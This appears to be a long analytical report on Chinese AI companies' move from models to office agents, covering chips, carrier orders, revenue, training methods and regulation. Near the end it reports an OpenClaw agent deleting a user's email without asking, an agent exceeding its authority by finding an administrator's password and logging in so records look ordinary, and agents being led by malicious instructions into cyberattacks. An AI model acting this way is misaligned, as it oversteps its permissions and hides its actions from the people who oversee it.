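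China Telecom trained its Xing-4.1 model on a cluster of more than 10,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, using Huawei's own software framework. This shows that Chinese chips can be used for training, but not how well they perform. IT168 reports that the model ranks among the leading Chinese models for agents and code, but it does not name the tests. It also does not give the training time or cost, which would show how much the company gave up by using Ascend. For political reasons, a state-owned carrier may also accept a higher cost than a private developer could.

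Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. It says these chips will fully support training very large models by the first quarter of 2027. In that quarter, T-Head plans to begin mass production of the Zhenwu V900, a new chip with three times the computing performance of the current M890. Alibaba's lower forecast for cloud growth suggests that the company is struggling for now to make enough chips. It expects cloud growth to return to above 50 percent in 2028, when it hopes to have many more chips.

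### The carriers' orders

The carriers are large and reliable customers for Chinese chips. In August, China Mobile's purchases of Huawei Ascend systems reached 3.35 billion yuan for more than 10,000 cards, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). In September it invited bids for another 20,480 cards, with networking and storage equipment. Five makers of servers with Chinese chips won the whole order, worth about 11.6 billion yuan, according to 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026). One of the five belongs to Dahua, in which China Mobile owns more than 5 percent.

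In November, China Mobile began a second purchasing round, for 52,160 cards. At the first round's price, the cards would cost almost 30 billion yuan. 东方财富网's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026) puts the combined value of this round and China Telecom's order at more than 55 billion yuan.

The first round cost about 570,000 yuan ($85,000) per card, including the other equipment. The August systems cost at most 335,000 yuan per card. Prices may have risen steeply, but the newer cards may also be more powerful, and the two orders may not include the same equipment.

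These orders would add only about 4 percent to China's AI computing capacity, which was 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, up 146 percent in a year, according to Xinhua. This estimate assumes that each of China Telecom's servers holds eight cards, as the August systems did, so that its order and China Mobile's last two come to about 115,000 cards. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, those cards would provide 115 exaflops.

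Raising capacity tenfold from 2,592 exaflops would take about 23 million more cards. At the same price of 570,000 yuan each, they would cost 13 trillion yuan, or 30 percent of all fixed-asset investment in China this year. If cards became three times as fast at the same price, the cost would still be more than 4 trillion yuan, about seven times the spending that CCTV reported. Companies could not pay for tenfold growth in hardware for even one year, though more efficient models and software could meet part of the demand without new chips.

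China Mobile's own plans are much more modest. It expects its AI computing capacity to double in each of the next two years and plans to invest more than 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027.

The government also has a national plan, whose targets include a cumulative 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030 and clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 or more AI cards, according to Xinhua. If the total covers the five years from 2026, it averages 760 billion yuan a year, but it also includes spending on infrastructure such as mobile networks and optical fibre. Xinhua mentions no quota for domestic suppliers. A formal quota might change little for carriers, since China Mobile's recent orders have gone to Huawei systems and other servers with Chinese chips.

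### Electricity

Electricity is probably less of a constraint than chips. At the same assumed speed, 2,592 exaflops would require about 2.6 million chips. If each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they would need about 4 gigawatts. China Telecom's data centres alone have nearly twice that capacity, although much of it serves ordinary computers. China's power stations have a combined capacity of more than 3,000 gigawatts.

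Getting enough power to one site is harder, because a gigawatt park uses as much electricity as a large power station can produce. It needs strong grid connections as well as cooling. China Telecom has 16 parks of around 100 megawatts and plans to build gigawatt ones. Ke said the company would plan computing and power supply together and treat water as an important factor in choosing sites. Alibaba has put its new supernodes in Ulanqab and Zhongwei, two northern cities far from its main customers on the coast but close to large supplies of wind, solar and coal power.

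Chinese chips could make the problem worse if they need more electricity for the same work. But even at twice the power per operation, today's capacity would need only about 8 gigawatts, so an electricity shortage is more likely to delay particular parks than to limit computing capacity nationwide.

### Whether scarce chips push China towards applications

One explanation for the shift to agents is that Chinese companies can't get enough advanced chips to compete on ever larger models, so they focus on earning money from the models they have. The evidence above gives this some support. Chinese chips appear to work better for inference than for training, and Moonshot expects new models to take longer without foreign chips. A company that can release only one major model a year has more reason to build products around it. Tencent says its cloud revenue depends on inference, much of it for small,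 efficient models that need fewer chips.

But agents also need a lot of computing power, so a chip shortage can hold back applications as well as models. A company that is short of chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving its customers, and a popular agent makes that choice harder. Alibaba, for example, forecast slower growth in the cloud business through which it sells AI because of the new controls.

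Chinese companies are also still developing models. Alibaba is training a new Qwen, China Telecom has trained Xing-4.1, and some of Tencent's advance payments are for its Hy models.

American companies are also shifting to agents, with far more computing power. Microsoft expects to spend $170 billion this year, and developers already use its Copilot coding agent heavily. Agents are evidently spreading even where chips are plentiful, probably because models can now finish useful work that customers will pay for. The chip shortage better explains why Chinese companies rely on smaller models, careful tuning and Chinese chips for inference than why they are shifting to agents.

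## What Chinese companies are building and selling

The phrase "from models to agents" implies that Chinese companies now compete over agents, earn their money from agents, and put less into models. They were competing over agents well before the institute's report came out, and still are. Their income from agents is growing very fast but is still small, and their spending on models has gone up.

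### The July reorganisations

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all reorganised around office agents within about three weeks in July 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *办公级Agent三国杀一触即发* (2026). Tencent moved the team behind its QClaw agent into the team behind another agent, WorkBuddy. About ten days later, Alibaba combined the products QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun into Qwen Office (千问办公) and put its workplace chat platform, DingTalk, in charge.

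ByteDance followed on 30 July, merging the product teams of its chatbot, Doubao, and its rival to DingTalk, Feishu (known abroad as Lark), according to TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026). Feishu's sales staff joined Volcano Engine, the group's cloud business, so one organisation now sells both office software and access to models.

All three companies had let several teams build competing agents after OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, became popular early in the year. This was a cheap way to find out what customers wanted, but the teams duplicated work and competed for staff. According to 华尔街见闻's *抢夺企业Agent入口！腾讯、阿里、字节新一轮大战一触即发*, even Alibaba's own employees mostly ignored Wukong and used QoderWork. WorkBuddy began as an internal tool built by about ten people. By June, according to the research firm Analysys,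 it had 20.97 million desktop visits a month, more than ByteDance's Trae (12.79 million) and QoderWork (7.88 million) combined.

ByteDance launched its merged product, Doubao Work, on 25 August. It was also moving the teams behind Trae and its agent-building tool Coze into Doubao, according to eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work*, which cites Bloomberg. TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) reports that on 3 December ByteDance opened a feature that lets companies create agents for several employees to share.

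Chinese AI executives had been calling for this change since at least January, when several said at a Tsinghua University meeting that chatbots were nearing their limits and the industry should turn to agents (Du, 2026, *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*). The companies still spent billions of yuan on the consumer market first. During the Spring Festival, they gave away cash and milk tea to get people to try their chatbots. Giveaways work less well for office agents, because a company will soon drop even a cheap agent if it keeps making mistakes.

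### What the products do

| Company | Product | What it does | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao Work | Splits a job into steps and works with Feishu's documents, spreadsheets, meetings and chats | Mainly its own |
| ByteDance | TRAE Work | Began as a coding tool and now also does research, writing and data analysis | User chooses |
| Alibaba | Qwen Office | Takes jobs from a DingTalk chat and returns the results there; can read Feishu files with permission | Mainly its own |
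| Tencent | WorkBuddy | Works across files, a browser and other programs on a computer | User chooses |
| Tencent | Dayuan 大圆 | Uses the chats, emails, calendars and documents in WeCom, Tencent's workplace messenger | Includes its own Hy4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax Design | Plans, generates and edits images and video | Its own H3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Harness | Gives developers open-source code for building agents | Developer chooses |

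The office products are hard to tell apart on ordinary jobs because all of them can search for material, read files, analyse a spreadsheet and make slides. They differ more in how they reach customers. An Alibaba salesperson told 虎嗅网's source that Qwen Office is easier to sell through DingTalk. A company on DingTalk has already recorded who works there and who may see which files, so it has less to set up and learn.

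MiniMax Design does a narrower kind of work. For example, a customer who wants an advertisement for a teapot could supply a photograph and a slogan. The agent decides what other pictures, video and sound it needs, and which parts of the photograph must stay the same. It then writes prompts suited to the H3 model and edits the results. MiniMax built knowledge of H3's strengths and limits into the agent, so the customer doesn't have to learn how to prompt the model (Chen, 2026, *From building models to task execution*).

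DeepSeek released its agent harness, DeepSeek Harness, on 13 August. Each part is a plug-in, including the tools, the storage, the main loop and the sandbox (a closed area where an agent can run code without damaging anything else). A bank could therefore replace the storage with its own system, or DeepSeek's model with another company's, and keep the rest. The code is free, so DeepSeek earns nothing directly from it, but developers who use it may also pay for DeepSeek's models.

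Tencent is also trying to reach people who would never install an office agent. In March it launched ClawBot, which appears as a contact in WeChat and passes tasks to OpenClaw, according to Fortune (2026). Its newer WeChat assistant, Xiaowei, has 30 million daily users, but that count may include people who only ask it questions.

### Who opens an app and who hands over work

The largest user figures cover people who use AI of any kind. QuestMobile, a Chinese mobile internet analytics firm, counted 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants in September 2026, 44 percent more than a year earlier. That is more than four fifths of China's population and far above the 700 million generative AI users in the official study mentioned earlier. QuestMobile's count probably includes people who use an assistant inside another app or built into their phone.

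*中 AI 시장, 실행력 중심으로 전환* (Kim Hyeonmin 김현민, 2026) reports that apps made mainly for AI have 546 million monthly users, up 82 percent. A monthly user is normally anyone who opened the app at least once that month. On average, users opened an app 88.2 times and spent 173.5 minutes in it, or about two minutes per visit, compared with about two minutes and ten seconds a year earlier.

Visits this short suggest that people are asking questions rather than supervising an agent's work, but a person could also set a task in 30 seconds and close the app while the agent continues. QuestMobile also counted 142 million monthly users of AI office products, up 51 percent. These products are closer to agents, but the count could include people who only want help with a sentence in a letter.

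The companies' own figures for office agents are much lower. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reports that in early November WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and Doubao Work more than 8 million. Even if nobody used both, they would total about 18 million people. Doubao's chatbot alone had 100 million daily users over the New Year holiday in February.

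Token use gives a better idea of what those people are doing. WorkBuddy used more than 100 trillion tokens a day in early November, as many as all of China used daily at the end of 2025. That is about 10 million per daily user, enough for ten of the thirty-step software repairs described earlier or at least 5,000 chat answers. A person couldn't read that many answers in a day, so agents must be doing most of this work. The average may combine a small group of programmers whose agents run for a very long time with a large group of users who seldom give an agent a task.

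Some evidence suggests that the users include non-programmers. 华尔街见闻 reports that after WorkBuddy's public trial, the number of users grew fastest among staff in personnel, administration, operations and finance, and among production-line engineers. This supports the institute's claim that agents let people without specialist skills do complicated tasks. But the account gives no numbers, and growth in users doesn't show how often the agent did the job correctly.

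Company adoption is harder to judge. 钛媒体's *腾讯为AI付全款* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said WorkBuddy's enterprise version had reached 60 percent of China's top 100 companies since its launch in June. A bank with 50 people testing WorkBuddy could count toward that figure the same as one that runs its whole back office on it.

In a more cautious study by 36Kr's research institute, agents for general company work are the furthest along, in early commercial use. Agents for particular industries are moving from pilots to wider use, and sellers of consumer agents are still testing ways to charge. Agents in devices and robots are at an even earlier stage, according to Kim's earlier article *中 AI 에이전트 시장, '대화'에서 '실행'으로* (2026).

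### What agents earn

Lau said that WorkBuddy's sales over the latest seven days were equal to more than $500 million a year (about 3.3 billion yuan), which works out to roughly $10 million for the week. WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue. ByteDance reported over 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from companies using Doubao Work within three months of its launch. Recurring revenue is a yearly rate based on current contracts, so ByteDance had not yet received that much.

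Together the two products bring in around 5.3 billion yuan a year, less than 1 percent of the 600 billion yuan that CCTV reported for AI capital spending. WorkBuddy accounts for about 0.4 percent of Tencent's total revenue, most of which still comes from games, advertising, payments and other services.

Losses on Tencent's newer AI products reduced its operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 10.2 billion in the second. WorkBuddy brings in about 0.8 billion yuan a quarter. The total loss also covers the Hy models, the chatbot Yuanbao, the coding agent CodeBuddy and Xiaowei, so it doesn't show whether WorkBuddy loses money by itself.

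A rough estimate suggests that WorkBuddy's revenue almost covers the cost of its chips. In the earlier calculation, which assumed heavy caching and a model with 30 billion active parameters, processing China's 274 trillion tokens a day took 85,000 chips. WorkBuddy's 100 trillion would then need about 31,000. At the 570,000 yuan per card that China Mobile paid, they would cost almost 18 billion yuan, or 3.5 billion a year over five years. That is slightly more than WorkBuddy's annualised revenue, and it excludes electricity, staff and marketing.

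In November Tencent released a smaller model, Hy4 flash, with 12 billion active parameters. By the same calculation, it would need 12,000 chips, costing 1.4 billion yuan a year. In Tencent's own tests, it cost a twentieth as much per task as the full Hy4, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). WorkBuddy's profit may therefore depend on how many tasks users are willing to give the cheaper model.

Tencent charges for WorkBuddy by the token instead of by software subscription, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026), so its revenue rises when agents take on longer jobs. But that revenue averages only about 0.09 yuan per million tokens, a fifth of the average price implied by IDC's figures for Chinese models. Free use and discounts for cached tokens probably account for much of the difference, which makes a large token count a poor guide to income even at a company that charges by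 the token.

MiniMax shows how companies that sell models can make money from agents. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $117 million, nearly four times that of a year earlier. Business services and its open platform, where developers pay to use its models, brought in 63 percent of that revenue. The year before, they brought in 30 percent, and the rest came from consumer products such as the video app Hailuo, according to Bu Shuqing 卜淑情 (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. MiniMax attributes part of the growth to customers running agents, which may be other companies' products that use MiniMax models.

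By August MiniMax had reached $800 million in annual recurring revenue, according to 财新网's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). That is about $67 million a month, more than three times its average in the first half. Its gross margin was only 17.9 percent, so each dollar of service cost about 82 cents to provide, before research costs. About 61 percent of its revenue came from outside mainland China, so its sales are weak evidence of what Chinese customers will pay.

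Estimates of the whole agent market differ by a factor of more than 100.

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025, billion yuan | Forecast, billion yuan | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDC, which 36Kr cites | Agents for companies | 21.2 | 332 in 2029 | 99 percent |
| iiMedia | Agents | 80.4 | 696.8 in 2030 | 54 percent |
| "Industry data" in Chen's article | Agents | 2,600 | 20,100 in 2030 | 50 percent |

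The highest estimate can't refer to ordinary sales of agents, because it is more than double CAICT's figure for the entire Chinese AI industry in 2025, just over 1,200 billion yuan. It may include the value of goods and services that people buy with an agent's help, or the units may be wrong. CIDC's figure is the most relevant to the institute's claim because it covers paying companies, but at 21.2 billion yuan it is less than 2 percent of CAICT's total.

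### Whether companies are putting less into models

CAICT's breakdown of the industry, however, shows models growing faster than applications. Models and the software frameworks for building them made up only 7 percent of the industry in 2025, but that segment grew by 189 percent. The foundational segment, which includes infrastructure such as computing power, grew by 59 percent, and applications grew by 22 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026).

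These growth rates make it possible to work out the shares in 2024.

| Segment | 2024, billion yuan | 2025, billion yuan | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 541 | 660 | 63 percent | 55 percent |
| Foundational | 287 | 456 | 33 percent | 38 percent |
| Models and frameworks | 29 | 84 | 3 percent | 7 percent |

Applications' share fell in 2025, while models' share doubled. These figures don't contradict the institute, because the shift it describes may have begun only in 2026, but they show that the industry wasn't moving steadily towards applications before then. The size of a segment also doesn't measure how much effort companies put into it. A company's sales of model access to people who build agents may count towards the models segment, while its spending on training may not count there at all.

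MiniMax reported spending $297 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier and two and a half times its revenue. Tencent's reported research spending rose 42 percent in the third quarter, to 32.4 billion yuan. Both totals include work on agents and other products, so spending on models may not have risen as much. But Tencent also increased both the initial and later training of Hy4 without making the model larger, and it has released a major version of Hy about every two months this year.

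Among other Chinese developers, DeepSeek released V4 Pro and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. 钛媒体's *MiniMax最值钱的东西不在财报里*, an analysis of MiniMax's half-year results, argues that three new models due by the end of the year matter more to the company than its revenue.

However, CAICT reported in January that far fewer companies were still actively developing base models, the general models on which others build. A company that stops training its own model and builds an agent on DeepSeek's has moved from models to agents, so the institute's description fits it better than it fits the industry's leaders.

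These leaders still trail the best closed American models, whose parameters are private. Speakers at the January meeting warned that the gap was wide and might grow. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, told a British podcast that the last 5 percent of the gap may be much harder to close than the first 95 percent, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax怎样实现AGI ？*. If he is right, Chinese developers could keep improving quickly without ever catching up.

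Slower releases would widen the gap. If a new model starts three months behind and its developer takes a year to replace it, the model will be fifteen months behind by the end of that year unless the leaders also slow down. Moonshot has warned that its releases could be that far apart if it loses access to foreign chips. Other Chinese developers may release better models in the meantime, which would keep the national gap smaller than any one company's.

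Chinese companies have led on some agent tests. In July, an agent from Intelligence-Indeed took first place on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, by completing 90.2 percent of the tasks. The score depends on both the model and the software around it, so well-designed software can make up for a somewhat weaker model.

### How a model learns to be an agent

Much of the work on models is now also work on agents, so the choice between them is less sharp for companies than the institute's wording suggests. CAICT expects agent abilities to become a standard part of every large model. One of its examples is Zhipu's GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, coding and agent skills in a single model.

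Developers teach these skills mainly through reinforcement learning. According to CAICT, the most widely used method for large models is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model tries a software repair eight times and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a constant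 supply of tasks that the model completes only some of the time.

To train a model for agent work, a developer needs a sandbox with realistic files and programs, tools for the model to use, and a way to score the outcome. A product like DeepSeek Harness needs most of these too, so engineers who improve the sandbox for customers may also be improving the environment for training the next model.

Tencent says its model and agent teams design Hy4 and its products together. It also had 213 finance specialists try Hy4 on 579 real tasks. When a developer judges its models by such work, improving the models also improves its agents.

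Office work is harder to score than software because a market report has no tests to pass. Records of real use could help. A user might ask for an industry report, move two sections and add a missing source before accepting it. Those corrections would show what was wrong with the first draft, which the finished report alone would not. 虎嗅网 suggests the three companies may have reorganised partly to obtain such records, but quotes no one at the companies confirming this.

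There seems to be demand for the data. The head of an AI platform company in Shanghai said that model developers had approached the company for records of long tasks and were paying high prices for them. If so, developers can't yet get enough of these records from their own products. Customers may not let them train on confidential documents, and many recorded jobs are probably too easy or too messy to be useful.

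### American companies sell agents too

Companies outside China are also turning to agents. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a new company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other investors. Its engineers will work inside client companies and build systems around those companies' existing procedures. A week later OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion. It planned to buy Tomoro, a consultancy whose roughly 150 engineers and deployment specialists would join it.

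Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance mostly sell agents as additions to chat and office platforms that customers already have. The new American ventures instead place engineers with a customer, which is expensive but lets them fit an agent to unusual procedures. The difference is one of emphasis, since American companies also sell agents as ordinary software and Chinese companies also do custom work.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) reported that many Chinese companies never got used to paying for online software. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist of the Chinese company AInnovation, said that American business software is mature, so an agent there can take over from the person operating it. The difference could slow the adoption of agents in China or speed it up, since a company with little software to replace may be more willing to start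 with an agent. Zhang was more cautious and said that AI office products still had to prove their benefits. AInnovation sells AI systems tailored to companies, so it gains if customers doubt general-purpose products.

Cheap agents from the large companies could also hurt older software firms. In July, Goldman Sachs advised investors to sell shares in Kingsoft Office, which makes the WPS office programs, partly because rivals were offering AI tools at lower prices.

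### What this does to research

Agents can slow research by taking chips away from it. Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, said cloud revenue grew faster partly because the company had devoted more computing power to selling access to models and renting out chips. On the day Hy4 became available in WorkBuddy, so many users reached their limits that Tencent increased capacity tenfold. If WorkBuddy needs 31,000 chips, as estimated above, it permanently occupies about twice as many as Meta used for 54 days to train Llama 3. Some of those chips, though not all, would suit training.

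Lau compared the AI spending to building a factory, because the same infrastructure can later train models as well as produce tokens. That is true over several years, but in any given week, chips being used to process customers' requests can't be used for experiments.

Income from agents could pay for more chips, but so far it covers little of the cost of research. MiniMax's gross profit in the first half of 2026 was about $21 million, equal to 7 percent of its research spending. Investors paid for most of the rest. They may be more willing to invest when revenue is growing fast, so agents could help companies raise money for research well before the agents make a profit.

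Agents can also do some AI research. AI already writes most of the new code at China Telecom, though writing code for a carrier is different from designing a better model. CAICT describes systems that go further, such as AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, in which a model proposes a change to a program, tests it and builds on what worked. There seems to be no public measurement of how much agents speed up research at any Chinese AI lab.

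The effect probably depends on chips as well. If researchers spend half of a project writing code and half waiting for experiments, agents that make coding five times faster would cut the project to 60 percent of its original length. At a lab with fewer chips, where experiments take up 80 percent of the project, the same agents would cut it only to 84 percent. Agents could save chip time by spotting bad ideas before anyone tests them, but where chips are scarce, faster coding alone mostly lengthens the queue of experiments.

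## What the government wants from agents and how it regulates them

The Chinese government had been promoting agents for just over a year when CCTV covered the institute's report. It also expects state-owned carriers such as China Telecom to help, so the shift the report describes is partly one that the company's owner asked for.

### The targets

The policy began in August 2025, when the State Council sent provincial governments and ministries its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The initiative, usually called "AI Plus", means adding AI to existing activities, from scientific research and factories to health care and public administration. The State Council wants the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It asked for more fiscal and financial support, long-term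 investment and government procurement, but didn't specify an amount of money.

The target rate has no stated denominator, which could be people, companies or devices. The Chinese text is broader than most English summaries because the word 等 after "agents" extends the target to unnamed applications. The smart devices include AI phones, connected cars, home appliances and wearables.

In January 2026, the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other central bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which sets a target of 1,000 "high-level industrial intelligent agents" by 2027. The eight bodies want leading companies and centrally owned state enterprises to be the first to develop agents and open their own operations to them. They also promise support for telecommunications operators that provide AI services to industry, as China Telecom already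 does.

Local governments have to provide much of the money, and the eight bodies encourage them to hand out vouchers for computing power and models. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission responded in July by offering up to 20 million yuan for technical work in areas including industrial agents, and up to 10 million yuan for security systems for industrial models and agents.

The figure of 1,000 agents comes from an English translation of the plan by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A Chinese copy on the website of the financial news service 财联社 has nearly the same list of goals but leaves out the agents. It also differs in a sentence about computing platforms, so it is probably another version of the text. The translation is the better guide to what the ministry published, because CSET's translator worked from the ministry's own web page.

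Even so, 1,000 agents is a small target. ZTE has more than 80 at its Nanjing base, so thirteen such sites would meet it if all their agents counted as "high-level", a term the list of goals doesn't define. The target makes more sense if the agents are meant as showpieces. China Policy's *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* calls the approach "benchmark-and-replicate", in which officials prove that an application works at a leading company, then encourage others in the supply chain to copy it cheaply. So far, state enterprises and giants such as Huawei dominate industrial adoption, and they favour single uses such as visual inspection over changing whole processes.

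In March 2026, the premier's annual report to the legislature mentioned agents for the first time, according to Li Jiaying's *China's digital push accelerates* (2026). In that report, the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), Premier Li Qiang promised to speed up the use of smart devices and agents and encouraged large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026). Xinhua's article gives no figure, deadline or budget for agents.

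The institute's claim about deploying agents at scale and making money from applications closely resembles the premier's wording from six months earlier. This resemblance makes the claim weaker independent evidence of a shift, because researchers at a state-owned company have good reason to describe the industry in the government's terms. The reorganisations at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are better evidence, since those companies were also responding to competition and to the popularity of OpenClaw.

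The five-year plan for the communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, covers 2026 to 2030. It is mainly about the networks agents will use and has no numerical target for agents. Planners want to upgrade the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses, so that an agent can have a registered identity that other agents can look up and check. They also want test networks, service nodes abroad and a system that monitors agents from registration to retirement.

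The plan's other numbers are far more modest than the institute's forecasts. AI computing capacity would rise from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, or 44 percent a year, while Rao expects demand to grow nearly tenfold a year. The 3.8 trillion yuan planned for information infrastructure is slightly more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five years. Planners expect combined revenue at the carriers and larger internet companies to grow by 1.5 percent a year, to 4.1 trillion yuan. Official targets are often cautious, and computing capacity had already reached 2,592 exaflops by September. But if agents are about to bring in very large sums, the planners must expect most of that money to replace existing revenue or go to other kinds of company.

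### How adoption can rise without much use

Local governments set their own adoption targets based on the national one. Chongqing's municipal government aims to pass 70 percent in 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and 80 percent in 2027. Its later plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national target of 90 percent for 2030.

If a software update adds an agent to 7 million of a city's 10 million phones, officials who count devices would put adoption at 70 percent, even if only 200,000 owners ever give the agent a task. Counting companies can also mislead, because a factory with 500 workers and one agent that checks invoices would count as much as a factory that runs its whole production schedule with agents. The target also combines agents with smart devices, so a city might reach it on devices alone.

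Several counts of Chinese AI users in earlier sections depend heavily on how "user" is defined. The shares below are of a population of 1.4 billion.

| Who counts as an adopter | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users of general AI assistants, September 2026 | 1.157 billion | 83 percent |
| Users of generative AI, June 2026 | over 700 million | 50 percent |
| Monthly users of AI office products, September 2026 | 142 million | 10 percent |
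| Daily users of WorkBuddy or Doubao Work, November 2026 | about 18 million | 1.3 percent |

China has already passed its 2027 target on the broadest count, but has barely started on the narrowest. The narrowest count covers only two products, but it comes closest to measuring whether people hand work over to agents.

Local officials have little reason to choose a strict count. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the state judges regional leaders on four measures: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). A city can improve on the first three by attracting companies that make agents, whether or not its residents use the agents.

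The method for measuring use may still improve, since in May 2026 three central agencies promised a comprehensive set of indicators for the development of agents. Counting the tasks that agents finish and people accept would come much closer to measuring use, but companies would have to keep and share the records.

### The first national policy on agents

The promise of indicators is part of a policy that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued on 8 May with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. The policy lists 19 areas of use, from scientific research to tendering for contracts. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full English translation. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the agencies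 acted because agents have a lot of autonomy and wide access to people's systems, which can lead to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

The policy sets out principles and tasks for officials. It imposes no fines, and in many of its 38 points the government asks agencies to study or explore something.

The agencies want developers to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions for which the agent needs authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. An office agent, for example, might be free to draft an email, need approval to send it, and have no power to sign a contract. The policy doesn't assign particular actions to these categories, leaving that to later standards and to the companies. Users keep the right to know about whatever the agent does, and they have the final say. The OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta employee's email would have broken this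 principle, because it had been told to ask first.

The requirement for records is weaker. The agencies want to explore blockchain and similar technologies to make agents' actions verifiable and traceable, but only in "key application scenarios". They also propose identity platforms where developers could register an agent and declare what it can do.

The policy's largest gap is liability. It doesn't settle who pays if one company's agent, running on another's phone, uses a third company's app and books a traveller on the wrong flight. It calls for platforms and service providers to define rights and responsibilities in their own rules and user agreements. A registered identity would help the traveller find out whose agent made the mistake, but the user agreement might still put the loss on the traveller.

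The rules are stricter for agents in sensitive sectors, where regulators will decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, they rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, the platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation. The office agents that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance sell would mostly fall under these lighter rules. Geopolitechs expects much higher compliance costs for agents in areas such as finance, medicine and the courts, where a good model alone won't be enough to win business.

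### Phones with agents inside

The industry ministry went further on 6 November, when it issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. These devices already need a licence to connect to China's telecommunications networks, so the ministry can enforce its requirements by withholding the licence.

Manufacturers must now have the agent tested with the device before they get the licence, and the device must pass a fraud-risk assessment, according to 每经网. Each agent should carry a unique identity code based on national standards. If a manufacturer later makes a major change, it must inform the ministry and have the device retested. Retesting matters because an update can turn an assistant that only answers questions into one that makes payments.

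The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps, Xinhua reported. A shopping app that earns money from advertising has a reason to refuse, since an agent doesn't look at advertisements. If many popular apps refuse, a phone's agent could pass every test and still be unable to finish a job that needs several apps.

Shanghai Securities News describes the notice as the first to bring devices with built-in agents into the licensing system. The licences could also give officials an easy way to measure adoption, because they would identify every phone model with an agent. Combined with sales figures, the licences would show how many people own such a phone, but not how many use the agent.

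### Older rules, standards and warnings

Agents that serve the public also come under China's rules for generative AI. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Systems that a company uses only internally are exempt, including a bank's in-house agent that moves money. The rules mainly address what a model writes and offer little protection against harmful actions, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

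In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft revision of China's general rules for internet services, which date from 2000. The draft would require every internet information service to get approval from the telecommunications authorities, and would add a section on AI that includes labels for AI-generated content. Wang Limei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that such services now include agents and that a single approval system would ensure basic security before launch.

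Technical standards for agents came before the May policy. The China Software Industry Association issued security requirements for agents' actions in October 2025. Those requirements are voluntary, but the May policy supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security.

In November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Chinese video business, Douyin, launched a self-discipline pact for agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to People's Daily Online. It covers both trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. The May policy had asked large companies for rules of this kind, so the idea came partly from the government.

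Official researchers have been blunter about the danger of giving an agent wide access to a computer. On the same day as the phone notice, the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state research institute, published a list of ten risks, including agents that exceed their authority. According to the article on 东方财富网, such an agent finds and uses more powerful credentials without asking the user, and leaves no record of approval. For example, an agent that lacks permission to restart a server might find an administrator's password in a file and log in with it. The server's records would then show an ordinary administrator login. A commentary on 环球网 in May also warned that malicious instructions could lead agents such as OpenClaw to launch cyberattacks.

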